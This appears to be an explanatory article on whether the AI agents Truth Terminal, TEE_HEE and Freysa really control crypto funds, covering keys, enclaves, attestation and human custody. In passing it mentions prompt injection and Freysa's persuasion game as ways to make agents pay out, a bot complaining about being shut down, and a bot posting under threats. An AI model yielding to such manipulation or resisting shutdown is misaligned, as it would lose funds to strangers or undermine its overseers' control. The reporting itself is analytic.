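# AI agents said to control their own crypto funds: Truth Terminal, TEE_HEE and Freysa

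## What it means for an AI to control crypto funds

An AI agent is a program that combines a language model, which produces text, with software that acts on that text, for example by searching the web, posting on a social network or sending a payment. Cryptocurrency is digital money recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly with no bank in charge. AI agents can easily use cryptocurrency because a program can create a crypto address and receive money there without proving anyone's identity. Three experiments made such agents famous in 2024, and their makers or admirers described each agent as having its own money.

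Truth Terminal is a chatbot that the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey released on the social network X in June 2024. The following month, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), a discussion on their investment firm's website, presented it as an autonomous chatbot that had become a crypto millionaire. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people who build such agents, said that the chatbot independently manages its own wallet.

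TEE_HEE, another agent with an X account, went live on 29 October 2024. Its builders came from the AI company Nous Research and from Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain. In the launch post, Nous Research claimed that the agent alone controlled its X account and its Ethereum funds, and that outsiders could check this.

Freysa opened on 22 November 2024 as a game. Players paid to send messages to an agent that could transfer a prize pool, and a player who persuaded it to do so won the money (Willison, *0xfreysa/agent*). Hu and Rong call Freysa's decisions about the pool genuinely autonomous and write that humans could override them only by persuading the agent (*Sovereign Agents*, 2026).

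### Addresses, keys and contracts

A crypto address works like an account number that everyone can look up. An ordinary address has a private key, a secret number that authorizes payments from it. Signing a payment means using that key to compute a short code from the payment's details. Any computer on the network can check that the code matches the address, and nobody can feasibly produce the code without the key. A "wallet" is the software or device that stores keys and signs with them, while the coins are entries in the network's ledger.

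*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the field by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), says that in technical terms, owning a bitcoin means being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the Bitcoin blockchain. The ledger has no field for a name or for whether a person or a program signed. If two parties hold copies of the same key, their payments look the same. Custody, the practical ability to use a private key, can therefore lie with someone other than the supposed owner, or with several parties at once. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) says that in the standard arrangement, possession of the key "equals unilateral control".

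Mistakes are also permanent. A bank can often reverse a transfer to the wrong person, but *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) stresses that a blockchain does not allow this. One of its cases is an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which was supposed to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000.

Funds can also be held in a smart contract, a blockchain program that pays out money under coded rules. Marino and Juels write that nobody, including the creator, can change the code once it is live. Hu and Rong add that nobody can modify or end a contract unless its design gives someone that ability. This exception matters for prize pools and treasuries because a contract can include a function that lets one address withdraw everything, and whoever holds the key to that address then has custody of the funds.

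A memecoin is a token with no business behind it, whose price depends on attention. Anyone can make one about anything, so a token named after an agent is not evidence that the agent has any money. According to a timeline from Phala, a company that sells secure cloud computing, someone outside the TEE_HEE team created a token called $TEE 34 minutes after the team introduced the agent.

### From text to transaction

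*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a language model, called the core, and a set of tools it may use. The core takes in a transcript of all the text so far and returns text and a set of tool calls, each made up of a tool's name and the text to pass to it. Software around the model runs those tools, appends their results to the transcript and feeds the longer transcript back to the core.

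To make a payment, the model might write the name of a payment tool, a recipient's address and an amount. A conventional program then has to read this text, perhaps compare the amount with a spending limit, build a transaction, sign it with the private key and send it to the network. The model doesn't need the key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends keeping the two separate, so that an agent never has a long-lived key in its working memory or files. A person could also read the model's text and press "send" by hand, and the blockchain record would look the same.

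This is why saying "the AI has a wallet" reveals little about who controls the funds. The phrase fits a bot whose creator keeps the key on a phone and makes payments when the bot generates text requesting them. It also fits a program on a rented server that signs every payment the model initiates, using a key stored in a file that the server's administrator can read. Renting a server makes sense because large models need more computing power than most people have at home. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, starts from the problem that an agent needs a key to transact but may have to run on a machine its user cannot trust.

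Allen and colleagues describe the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous as a misconception in the field. They distinguish two senses of autonomy. One is acting on perception and learning instead of fixed rules, which current models already do to a large extent. The other is resistance to tampering and shutdown, which an agent on someone's server does not have. A wallet adds neither, but it does add automation, because payments can go out without a human approving each one.

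Some builders use special hardware to try to keep an agent's private key from the operator, meaning the people who deploy the agent and run its servers. An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, and whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read or alter. A program inside can generate a private key and sign with it without releasing it. As evidence of what code it is running, the enclave produces a remote attestation, a certificate traceable to the chip maker or cloud provider that contains a hash of that code. A hash is a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. An outsider can build the program from its published source, compute the hash and check whether it matches the one in the certificate.

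### Six powers over an agent's money

Custody is only part of control. Hu and Rong ask who can decisively intervene when something must stop, change or end. Grigor and colleagues point out that a dishonest host could replace an agent's model, tamper with its inputs, or fabricate or suppress its outputs, all without touching a key. Control can be divided into six powers, which different people may hold.

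Custody is the power to sign payments. Someone who never sees the key can still hold the power to decide which payments get signed. For example, an operator could run the model ten times on the same question and pass on only the answer that suits them, which Grigor and colleagues call cherry-picking. The operator has then made the choice, even though the model wrote every word of the answer.

Posting in a public agent's name moves no money directly, but whoever does it can announce a donation address or recommend a token, and readers who believe the agent wrote the post may donate or buy. Grigor and colleagues report that developers have already impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

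Changing an agent means altering its code, its model or its system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model. Supplying it means providing what it runs on, chiefly a server and access to a model. Hu and colleagues point out that most agents reach their model through a company's paid service, so the company can halt an agent at once by banning the account. The last power is stopping the agent. This overlaps with supply, but an administrator can also end a program while somebody else is still paying for the server and model.

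An outsider who holds none of the six powers may still take the money through prompt injection, which means giving the model text that it follows against its operator's instructions. This can happen even when the operator is honest and the key is safe.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

An operator's promise not to control an agent's funds is the weakest evidence that the operator doesn't control them. The team behind TEE_HEE made this point about passwords, explaining that people cannot deliberately forget a secret they have seen, and nobody else can verify that they have forgotten it. An operator gains little by admitting to control, so an admission deserves more weight than a denial. Protos reported in *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* that Ayrey describes Truth Terminal as semi-autonomous and often reliant on human discretion, which is stronger evidence than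 other people's enthusiastic descriptions, however many there are.

Published code comes next. Readers can search it for a withdrawal function, a hidden instruction or a way to push updates to learn who could change the agent, but this only works if the published code is the code that runs. For a program on a private server, publication alone doesn't prove that, so readers have to take the publisher's word for it.

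A blockchain record is hard to fake. It proves that a payment happened, when, for how much, and that a valid signature authorized it. It can also disprove a claim that an agent made a payment, for instance if the money left the address while the agent was offline. It cannot show who used the key or whether a model was involved in the decision. An outsider can learn more about a smart contract, because the code the network executes is on the blockchain. The code shows which addresses may trigger a payout or change the rules, but not who holds the keys to those addresses.

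Attestation is the strongest evidence for anything that happens off the blockchain, because only attestation ties published code to a running machine. It can establish who can sign, if the attested code creates the key inside the enclave and has no way to release it. It can also establish who can post, if the account's password is inside the enclave too, and who can change the agent, if the code accepts no updates. But an attestation covers only what is in the enclave. TEE_HEE's program ran in one, but its language model ran elsewhere, and the team wrote that they trusted a company called OpenRouter to pass their requests to the model faithfully. Allen and colleagues add that if the code is secret, an attestation certificate by itself shows only that some program ran. The hardware may also have flaws, and its maker may not have built it as promised.

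The power to decide is harder to establish. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that attached a proof to each decision, using notarized transcripts of its encrypted connection to the model's provider. Each decision with a proof took 5.8 seconds on average, which is acceptable for anyone who trades a few times a day. But the transcripts prove only that an answer came from the declared model. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can still withhold or delay an answer.

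No certificate can show that nobody can cut an agent's power. Useful evidence about who supplies the agent's resources and who can stop it includes who pays for the server, where the server is, and whose name is on the model account. One successful shutdown proves that someone can stop the agent, but a year of uninterrupted running is only weak evidence that nobody can. Nous Research volunteered that it could unplug the single machine on which TEE_HEE ran.

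The main test of whether an agent resists persuasion is to let people try to persuade it. An attestation doesn't help, because a program may run exactly as written and still contain a model that is easy to manipulate. Allen and colleagues similarly note that enclaves in general are poorly suited to detecting malicious content in new input.

### An invented agent with $1,000

Suppose Dana sets up an AI agent to tip open-source programmers, sends $1,000 to its address and announces that the agent now has its own money. Dana keeps a copy of the private key, pays for the server and the model, knows the password to the agent's X account and can edit the system prompt.

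In response to criticism, Dana then decides to put the key in an enclave. The enclave has to generate a new key, and Dana has to send the $1,000 to the new address, because the copy of the old key would still work. The prompt, the model connection and the rest of the agent's software stay on Dana's server.

| Power | Dana has a copy of the key | Only the key is in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Dana can spend the $1,000 directly, and so can the agent's software | Dana cannot extract the key, but the enclave signs any request that the software sends it |
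| Decide | Dana can ignore the model, or rerun it until a convenient answer appears | The same |
| Post | Dana can write posts as the agent | The same |
| Change | Dana can rewrite the prompt and code or swap the model | The same, except for the small signing program inside the enclave |
| Supply | Dana pays for the server and the model; either company can cut the agent off | The same, except that the server must now have enclave hardware |
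| Stop | Dana can switch the agent off and still spend the money | Dana can switch it off, but must first get the money out |

The signing entry is the misleading one. Dana can now truthfully say that no human has the key, and publish an attestation to prove it. But Dana can also add a line to the prompt telling the model to send the full balance to a certain address. The model produces the tool call, the software forwards it and the enclave signs. More simply, Dana can skip the model and send the enclave a handwritten request, because a signing program that checks only a request's format can't distinguish it from one the model produced. Dana therefore still has custody, defined as the practical ability to use a key.

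To close that route, Dana would also have to move the prompt and the agent's software into the enclave, with code that accepts payment requests only from the model and blocks all edits. The model company would still be outside the enclave and could change the model's answers or stop providing them.

Sealing the key does make a server failure more serious. While Dana had a copy, a failure was only a nuisance, but if the only key is inside one machine with no backup, nobody can ever spend the $1,000 after that machine fails.

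Strangers can still persuade the agent to pay them in either version. If a programmer writes to the agent and talks the model into a $1,000 tip, the payment goes through whether the key is in a file or in an enclave. With only the key sealed, Dana could spot a suspicious conversation and order the remaining money moved to safety. Once the prompt and software are sealed too, that order no longer works, and Dana can only shut the agent down unless the code includes an emergency exit.

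## Truth Terminal: who could move the money

Truth Terminal depends on people to sign its transactions. Ayrey wrote in October 2024 that he managed the bot's wallet, and according to later reports, small groups of people around him held the funds. It is less certain how many of them had to approve a payment and how much the bot's own words influenced them.

### Where the bot and its posts came from

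In March 2024, Ayrey had two copies of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's language model, talk to each other with no person in the conversation. He published the results on a website called Infinite Backrooms. *Slop World* (Pirate Wires, 2025) reports that his prompts had primed one copy with themes such as consciousness, while the other simulated a computer. Over about 9,000 conversations, the two copies produced, among other things, a joke religion about Goatse, an obscene picture that early web users tricked each other into opening.

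Ayrey next tried to make an AI version of himself that could talk to Claude endlessly. He took Llama 3.1, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and trained it further on logs of his own chats. A mistake in his code filled the training data with moments when something he said had made Claude refuse, and the new model was much cruder than he was. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that perhaps 500 megabytes of text had been enough for it to absorb his way of seeing things. This model became Truth Terminal, whose X account opened on 17 June 2024, according to *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* (Siwei Guai Guai, 2024).

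Accounts differ on how freely the bot posted. Arkham (2024), a company that analyses blockchain data, wrote that the X account let the bot tweet autonomously, and Horowitz and Andreessen said it generated its content independently. Ayrey has described a larger role for himself. Ettinger, in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become ...?*, reported in October 2024 that Ayrey had the account's log-ins and monitored the bot in real time. Ayrey said he did not post from the account and had deleted only two posts, both showing the Goatse image. In a statement that month, reproduced in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he added that the bot wrote all the tweets and that he put no information into its prompts.

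He described his work to Agnew as selecting "branches", meaning that the model produces possible continuations of a text and he picks the ones worth pursuing. *Truth Terminal*, by Solana Compass, recounts an October 2025 BBC interview in which he said that the bot reads its feed and drafts replies but cannot tweet without him. If a draft looks harmful, he said, he asks the model for more options and chooses the one that best matches what the AI seems to want.

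These accounts are mostly consistent, since the model could have written every word while Ayrey chose what to publish. But his remark that he did not post seems to conflict with the BBC's later description of him approving each tweet. He may have tightened the procedure in between, since Pirate Wires reports that he added a filter to reduce the bot's dealings with crypto accounts. Or he may have meant only that he didn't write the posts. The BBC's description is more detailed, and it gives Ayrey a veto over everything the bot publishes.

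### The $50,000 in bitcoin

In July 2024, the bot posted that it was discussing with Andreessen whether he would buy it and set it free. Ettinger reports that Andreessen asked whether a grant would do instead. The bot replied with a list that included a better processor, $10,000–15,000 for tuning its model and $20,000–30,000 for "financial security", and suggested a stipend for its creator. The two priced items came to $30,000–45,000, so a $50,000 grant left $5,000–20,000 for the processor and the stipend. In another post, quoted by Pirate Wires, the bot agreed to make money only in ways that suited its "core goals", which included fart jokes and poetry.

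*Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* (Walker, 2024) reports that Andreessen and Truth Terminal arranged the grant in a public thread on X on the evening of 9 July. Andreessen sent 0.86643115 bitcoin to an address that the bot's account had posted. He called it a no-strings-attached grant, so he had no say over whether the money was spent on the items in the bot's list.

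The bot could post an address without holding the private key. Arkham captioned a picture of the exchange as the bot "creating a wallet", but Ayrey or someone helping him almost certainly generated the key and supplied the address. An address is calculated from the private key, and a language model cannot reliably do that long calculation just by writing text. It would need a separate program, and the tools that Solana Compass says Ayrey first gave the bot were for reading and writing posts. Whoever generated the key could also keep a copy.

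The blockchain record does not show who could move the money. Ettinger found that most of the bitcoin moved on through a series of other wallets, and could not tell how the bot was interacting with the wallet, if at all. Protos stated outright that Andreessen knew he was donating to Ayrey and not to an AI agent. It quotes no statement from Andreessen to that effect, though a public request for a stipend for the bot's creator clearly hinted that a person was behind the account.

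### Who held the keys from October 2024

In October 2024, strangers launched GOAT, a memecoin named after Truth Terminal's Goatse posts that trades on Solana, a blockchain popular with memecoin traders. The strangers persuaded the bot to give them a Solana address and sent it nearly two million of the tokens. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*, published less than two weeks later, treated the power to sign transactions as something the bot might be given later.

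Ayrey's October statement is consistent with this. He wrote that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity designed to meet the bot's needs. He also said he would not adjust its token holdings until a transparent governance process was in place. This is the best evidence about custody in the episode, because Ayrey was in a position to know and the admission undercut the story that was making his bot famous.

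On 29 October, attackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and advertised a fake token, making about $600,000 before its price collapsed. Solana Compass, drawing on the crypto news site The Block, says that the attackers did not breach the bot's own account or wallets, and that the team afterwards moved the funds to new wallets. Moving the funds requires a signature with the old key, and somebody has to generate the new key. So people had working keys at that date too, and used them when they saw a security risk.

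By December, the funds could move only after sign-off from Ayrey and other members of a Truth Terminal council, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Solana Compass. This differs from the October statement but need not contradict it, since Ayrey had said then that he would hand the wallet over.

The wallet itself might enforce the council's role through m-of-n approval, which requires a set number of members to sign each payment, each with a separate key. Under a three-of-five rule, Ayrey could not pay anyone until two other members had also signed. Alternatively, Ayrey might have custody through a key that works alone, with only an understanding that he consults the council. Solana Compass describes "a small council" that holds the wallet, which fits either version. Outsiders can sometimes check, because many shared wallets are programs on the blockchain, where anyone can read the approvers'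 addresses and the number of approvals required.

In January 2025, Ayrey announced a foundation to take over the bot's wallet, intellectual property and management. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reported that a review had shown he was legally responsible for all three. The foundation's powers included hiring a team and buying computer hardware. *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* (Vasileva, 2025) adds that there was also a more practical motive, because lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to the bot without leaving Ayrey a huge tax bill on unrealized gains.

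A sale that same month shows Ayrey and the bot's financial committee making the decisions. The wallet held a large amount of Fartcoin, another memecoin that strangers had based on the bot's output. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025), Ayrey and the committee discussed the holdings at the beginning of January, accepted a private offer from an anonymous buyer and completed the deal on 21 January. The buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would affect the market price. Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*, quotes Ayrey's condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". Vasileva puts the amount sold at 15 million tokens, about three quarters of the wallet's Fartcoin. Part of the proceeds went into more GOAT. ChainCatcher's account does not describe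 the model taking any part in the sale or in how the proceeds were used.

The sale also tested Ayrey's October promise. When he announced it, he described a sustainable council structure as future work. The financial committee could count as the governance process he had promised, but it is hard to call a private sale to an anonymous buyer transparent. In any case, the promise placed no technical limit on the people with the keys, who could sell once they had decided to.

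Truth Terminal's legal structure was still unfinished when Solana Compass profiled it, in October 2025 or later. The profile says that a non-profit called the Truth Collective has existed since early 2025 to hold the wallets. But it also repeats the BBC's description of the Truth Collective as a *planned* non-profit, which would own the wallets and intellectual property until the law lets an AI own things. It adds that the project's official wiki still lists the "legal container" as in progress. Perhaps only a temporary body exists, since ChainCatcher reported in January 2025 that the foundation was a short-term solution.

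A foundation can own a wallet on paper, and a court may be able to hold its officers to its purposes, but a person still has to sign each payment or set up the software that signs it. Pirate Wires says Truth Terminal's foundation lets the AI enter into contracts with the help of "human custodians".

### What the holdings were worth

The bot's reported wealth grew more than a thousandfold in about half a year, with little of it coming from its own trades. Fans sent it tokens out of appreciation, and promoters sent them so that anyone who looked up the famous wallet would see their token's name, which Blockworks compares to a billboard. IQ.wiki, a crypto encyclopedia, reported that the bot's holdings included 1.93 million GOAT at one point in October 2024.

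| Date | Holding | Quoted value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2024 | 0.866 bitcoin | About $50,000 | Ettinger |
| Mid-October 2024 | Solana wallet | Just under $500,000 | Ettinger |
| October 2024 | Holdings including 1.93 million GOAT | More than $832,000 | IQ.wiki |
| Later in October 2024 | One token, SCOOP | Over $7 million, then $4.4 million the same day | Blockworks |
| January 2025 | More than 500 kinds of token | $43 million | Vasileva |
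| Early 2025, at the peak | All holdings | More than $66 million | Solana Compass |

These figures multiply the number of tokens by the latest market price. That works for $50,000 of bitcoin, which anyone can sell immediately without moving the price. The method is much less reliable for SCOOP, a token that fans created from an outline they found in the old Claude conversations. The outline included a request for half of the supply, so the fans sent that share to the bot's wallet, where SCOOP was briefly the largest holding. Nobody could have sold half of all SCOOP at the quoted price.

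An invented example shows how far a wallet's quoted value can exceed what its owner would get by selling. Suppose a wallet holds 500 million units of a token, and the only place to sell them is an automated trading pool that contains 100 million units and $1.4 million in cash. The pool's price is its cash divided by its tokens, or 1.4 cents, so the wallet's quoted value is $7 million. In a common design, trades must keep the product of the pool's two amounts constant. If the owner sells everything, the pool ends up with 600 million tokens, six times as many as before, so its cash falls to a sixth, or about $233,000. The owner receives roughly $1.17 million, and the price drops by 97%.

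Vasileva likewise writes that the owner could not readily sell the $43 million in tokens without essentially killing the projects behind them. One donated token, BORI, accounted for more than $25 million of the total. The Fartcoin was sold to a private buyer for the same reason. At $1.45, the market price Vasileva gives for 23 January, the 15 million tokens would have been worth almost $22 million, but neither Vasileva nor ChainCatcher reports what the buyer paid. The wallet had about 5.1 million Fartcoin left. Vasileva prints 5.1 billion, which doesn't fit the $7.41 million at which the article values them.

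Solana Compass says the holdings are worth far less than at their peak, but gives no current figure. Any estimate for 2026 would need a price for each token and some idea of how many buyers it still has.

### Ayrey's case for a guardian

Ayrey told Agnew that Truth Terminal speaks like a teenage boy but reasons like a toddler, and that it is basically a baby. On this view, the money belongs to the bot and an adult looks after it until the bot can, so human custody is not a flaw in the experiment.

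The bot's behaviour gives Ayrey good reason not to let it sign transactions itself. According to Pirate Wires, it once posted about a token because someone had threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. In conversations on a forum run by Upward Spiral, Ayrey's research lab, it repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. If it could sign, it would soon lose its funds to people who threatened or befriended it, and blockchain payments can't be reversed.

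A careless sale of a small token could also have wiped out its other holders. Protos argued that Ayrey, as the owner of the assets, had legal duties concerning advertising, disclosure and dealings with parties under sanctions. A chatbot cannot go to court over these duties, so a person has to answer for them. A person also has to choose between the bot's plans for the money. In one conversation that Ettinger quotes, those plans included more computing power, weird films, planting forests and improving itself.

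Ayrey took the bot's output seriously but kept a veto over it. He told the BBC that before the bot endorsed GOAT, he asked the model several times whether it backed the coin, got a yes each time, and approved the tweet. Asking repeatedly was a sensible precaution, because a single answer from a language model may be a fluke. Ayrey also disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, all of it from other people, and said he had not traded since the hype began because he knew too much about how the bot worked for that to be fair.

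Still, the comparison with a child fails on accountability. A court can remove a guardian who takes a child's money, but in October 2024 no obvious person could remove Ayrey, and Andreessen had attached no conditions to the grant. The council may have changed that, but only if Ayrey could not sign without it. His interests also overlapped with the bot's. He approved the bot's endorsement of GOAT, and his own GOAT holding was about two thirds the size of the bot's. Disclosing a conflict of interest like this helps outsiders allow for it but does not remove it.

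It is also difficult to establish what the bot wants. Ayrey trained the model on his own chats, picks among its drafts and can train it again. Upward Spiral has been doing roughly that, aiming to get AI models to absorb "pro-social" values, and Pirate Wires cites the bot's offers of money to Ayrey as an example of its new sweetness. There is no sign that he accepted. But a guardian who can shape a ward's wishes this much cannot use them to justify his own spending. Fabian Stelzer, a cognitive scientist interviewed by the BBC, doubts that the bot has any wishes, because he thinks today's models have no desires when nobody is prompting them.

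Guardianship could survive both objections if Ayrey based it on something more stable than his reading of the bot's drafts. The project's wiki already lists the bot's stated goals. If the foundation committed to spending money only on a fixed version of that list and published its accounts, outsiders could check its spending against the list. The arrangement would then resemble a charity with an unusual founding document more than parenthood, and it would matter much less whether the bot really wants anything.

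### The remaining powers

The evidence of human control is clearest for signing transactions, but people held the other powers too. Ayrey and a committee decided to sell Fartcoin. In October 2024, Ayrey said he would let the bot see its wallet balance and act on it. That would have given the bot better information for its requests but no way to carry them out. By 2025 at the latest, the bot needed Ayrey's approval to post, and X can suspend any account.

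Ayrey could also change the bot. Protos wrote that he modified its code, and the crypto filter and later training changed how it behaved. Protos also wrote that he could terminate it at any moment. Ayrey told Agnew that an early version of the model complained about being turned off when he had finished playing with it, so he had evidently shut it down before.

Truth Terminal was less exposed than most agents in only one respect. No model company could shut it down by banning an account, because anyone can download Llama. Someone still had to provide the machines and pay for them. Although the bot had millions of dollars in tokens to its name, it depended on Upward Spiral, the lab through which Ayrey runs it. The BBC reported in October 2025 that two venture firms and a private backer were funding the lab.

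Ayrey later connected the bot to a program called World Interface. He told the BBC that it lets the bot operate its own computer, browse the web and talk to other AIs. An agent with a computer can run wallet software and generate its own key, so World Interface might have let the bot sign for a small wallet. But Ayrey's team presumably administers the machine that would hold the key, so people could have signed for the same wallet. The bot would also have needed Ayrey's approval to announce the new address on X.

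The bot affected the money through people who read its output and acted on it. Its posts inspired strangers to create tokens, and its endorsement of GOAT brought in buyers and more donations. Ayrey told Agnew that the model's humour and "stickiness" had persuaded him to act on its behalf. If Ayrey and the council had stopped work for a month, nobody would have posted the bot's drafts or sent payments from the main wallets. They could have sold any token they found a buyer for without the model.

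## TEE_HEE: checking a claim that no human holds the key

Ayrey admitted that he managed Truth Terminal's wallet, but TEE_HEE's builders said that nobody, including themselves, could sign for their agent. This is harder to establish than Ayrey's admission because it concerns what people cannot do. The builders published a certificate, source code and a description of how the agent took over its accounts, so outsiders could check much of this claim.

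### The mechanical turk argument

Nous Research, which built TEE_HEE with Flashbots' Teleport project, cited Truth Terminal as an example of what it wanted to improve on. People copied that bot's output into X by hand and held the account's password, so followers could not tell whether the model or a person had written a post. The team called this the "mechanical turk problem", after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Nous conceded that the bot's operators might be relaying its words faithfully.

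Nobody can prove they have forgotten a password, so followers cannot tell whether a developer's promise to stay out of the account is honest, and they would not notice if someone started to interfere. To address this, the team had a program inside an enclave choose the password, so the developers never learned it.

In the README that accompanies the code, Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), the team set three requirements for true AI autonomy:

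- **Exclusive control:** only the AI has access to its accounts and resources.
- **Verifiable independence:** third parties can verify that no human intervenes.
- **Irrevocable delegation:** the transfer of control to the AI is technically irreversible.

All three concern access, not whose instructions the model follows, so an agent could meet them all and still follow its developers' system prompt exactly. The team nevertheless wrote that an AI without an attestation of exclusive ownership is just a sophisticated puppet. That doesn't follow, because an agent whose developer has destroyed every copy of a password is independent even if the developer can't prove it. An attested agent can also still be a puppet of whoever wrote its prompt or runs its model. The argument does shift the burden of proof, since outsiders have no reason to assume that a developer destroyed every copy if they could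 have kept one.

### How the agent took over its accounts

The Ethereum key was the easy part because the program generated it inside an enclave, so no earlier copy existed for anyone to keep. The enclave used Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) from the owner of the physical computer. The team wrote that the key would stay inside because the code would never send it to an outside service.

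The X account was harder, because the person who opened it knew its first password. X also gives account holders several ways to regain access, and the program had to close all of them to its makers. It did this in four steps.

1. The team gave the program the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program checked that there was none, generated a new password and replaced the old one.
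2. Using an automated browser, it logged in to X and replaced that password as well.
3. It linked the X account to the email account it had just taken over. It then deleted any phone number, disconnected any apps and ended all existing sessions.
4. It set up a local page that asked X for an access token, logged in and approved the request. An access token lets software use an account without the password. This one covered reading, posting and direct messages.

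The email account came first because whoever reads an account's email can usually reset its password. A phone number can also be used to reset it. An app the developers had connected earlier could have kept posting with its old token, and a browser already logged in might have stayed logged in.

Tokens are a weak point in most services that post on a user's behalf. *TEE-enabled Social Games*, a post on Flashbots' forum about an earlier experiment, points out that the owner of an ordinary X app keeps the raw tokens and may be tempted to use them later. TEE_HEE's token went to a program inside the enclave. The team preferred using a token to continuing to use the browser because the token gave the agent a cleaner interface and was less likely to trigger X's checks for unusual activity. After the program received the token, the agent posted every 30 minutes.

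This procedure locks out the developers but not the companies behind the accounts. X can suspend any user. Cock.li's administrators could presumably reset a mailbox on their own servers and then use it to reset the X password. Nous Research mentioned an alternative that avoids much of this trouble, in which the agent signs each post with its Ethereum key and readers ignore posts without a valid signature. An intruder with the password could still post under the agent's name but could not produce the signature.

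### What the certificate contains

Nous Research describes four important fields in the enclave's certificate. One is a hash of the virtual machine's image and starting parameters. Another holds data that the application chooses. The third shows whether the machine's firmware is up to date with a version known to be secure. The last is a chain of signatures leading back to Intel.

The team put the X account's name in the certificate's application data field and had the program request the certificate right after it changed the password. If the program works as published, a certificate with that name can exist only after the takeover. Without this step, the certificate would show that some enclave ran the right code, but not that it controlled this account.

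It is less clear whether the attestation covers the agent's money. Nous Research mentions only the account name in that field, not the Ethereum address. Phala, whose software ran the agent, writes that the attestation includes a key for verifying the agent's transactions and messages. If that key was the Ethereum key, the attestation covers the wallet directly. If not, the evidence depends on the agent's X account. Deep Tide TechFlow's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024) reports that the account's first post gave a wallet address. A reader would then have to establish that the address came from the key in the enclave and that the agent wrote the post after the handover, because a developer who still had the password could have posted any address.

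### Recomputing the hashes

Phala published a walkthrough for checking the certificate. Phala also made dstack, the framework that loaded the agent's program into the enclave, so the walkthrough is useful documentation but not an independent review.

The walkthrough centres on four registers called RTMR0 to RTMR3. Each register is a small slot where the processor stores a hash. Software can add entries to a register but cannot overwrite it. According to Phala, the first three describe how the operating system started, and RTMR3 describes what the machine loaded afterwards. TEE_HEE's RTMR3 had three entries: a hash of the system's files, an "app-id" that identifies the application, and a hash of a security certificate.

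A register has room for only one value, so the processor chains the entries together. It starts with 48 bytes of zeros. It appends the first entry, which is 32 bytes long and needs 16 zero bytes of padding, and computes the SHA-384 hash of the combined 96 bytes. SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 48-byte output, so the result takes the place of the zeros in the next round. In symbols, with e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the padded entries and ‖ for joining two strings of bytes:

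R₀ = 48 zero bytes

Rᵢ = SHA-384(Rᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), for i = 1, 2, 3

An outsider can do this calculation with the three entries from the machine's log and compare R₃ with the RTMR3 value in the certificate. Phala did so and got an exact match. Each round depends on the result of the one before, so changing, removing or reordering an entry would change the final value. Finding a different list that gives the same value is computationally infeasible.

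The match shows that the certificate covers this log, but the log is only as trustworthy as the software that wrote it. A doctored operating system could record the three expected entries and then run something else. Phala therefore also tells readers to check the registers for the operating system by starting the published system image with the same settings and comparing the results bit for bit.

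In the certificate that Phala printed, however, RTMR1 and RTMR2 are all zeros, the starting value of a register with no entries. Phala doesn't comment on this. The hash of the virtual machine's image may cover what these registers don't, since Nous Research says it covers the entire image, but Phala's printout omits that field. A careful checker would want to know which field covers the core of the operating system before relying on RTMR3.

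### A file with secrets in it

The app-id is the SHA-256 hash of a configuration file called docker-compose.yml. The file gives the name and hash of the container image, a package containing the agent's program and everything it needs to run. An outsider can download the image from the public library Docker Hub, compare its hash with the one in the file, and inspect its contents.

The team could not publish the complete file because dstack then also used it to pass secrets to the program, including API keys, which are passwords for paid online services. Deleting the keys first would have changed the file's hash, so it would no longer have matched the app-id.

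Phala solved this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about data without revealing the data. A short program reads the secret file and checks that the expected image name and hash appear at a certain position, and that the hash of the whole file matches the app-id. A system called RISC Zero runs the program and produces a proof that both checks succeeded. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the API keys.

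The proof covers only the image line. Other lines in this kind of file can start a second container, change the command that launches the first, or set options that alter how a program behaves. Phala published an excerpt that left out the environment settings, and the proof does not show that the hidden remainder is harmless, so outsiders had to trust the team on that. Phala expected to replace the method with a simpler one that kept secrets out of the file.

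It was also hard to verify that the image came from the published source code. Nous Research wrote that anybody could download the public code, reproduce the measurement and compare it with the certificate. But Phala wrote that its system image was not yet fully reproducible, so someone who built it from source might not get an identical file. For the agent's container image, Phala only encouraged developers to make such images reproducible in future. An outsider could confirm that a particular image was running and search it for back doors, but could not confirm its origin just by rebuilding it. Inspecting a finished image takes much more work than reading source code, and a subtle back door is easier to miss.

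People also couldn't check the claim until shortly after it was made. According to Phala's timeline, the team introduced the agent at 4:11 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October and released all the code at 7:19 p.m., by which time strangers were already trading the unrelated $TEE token. Nous Research's announcement still has "TODO" in place of the locations of the certificate and the two images, although it links to the certificate near the end.

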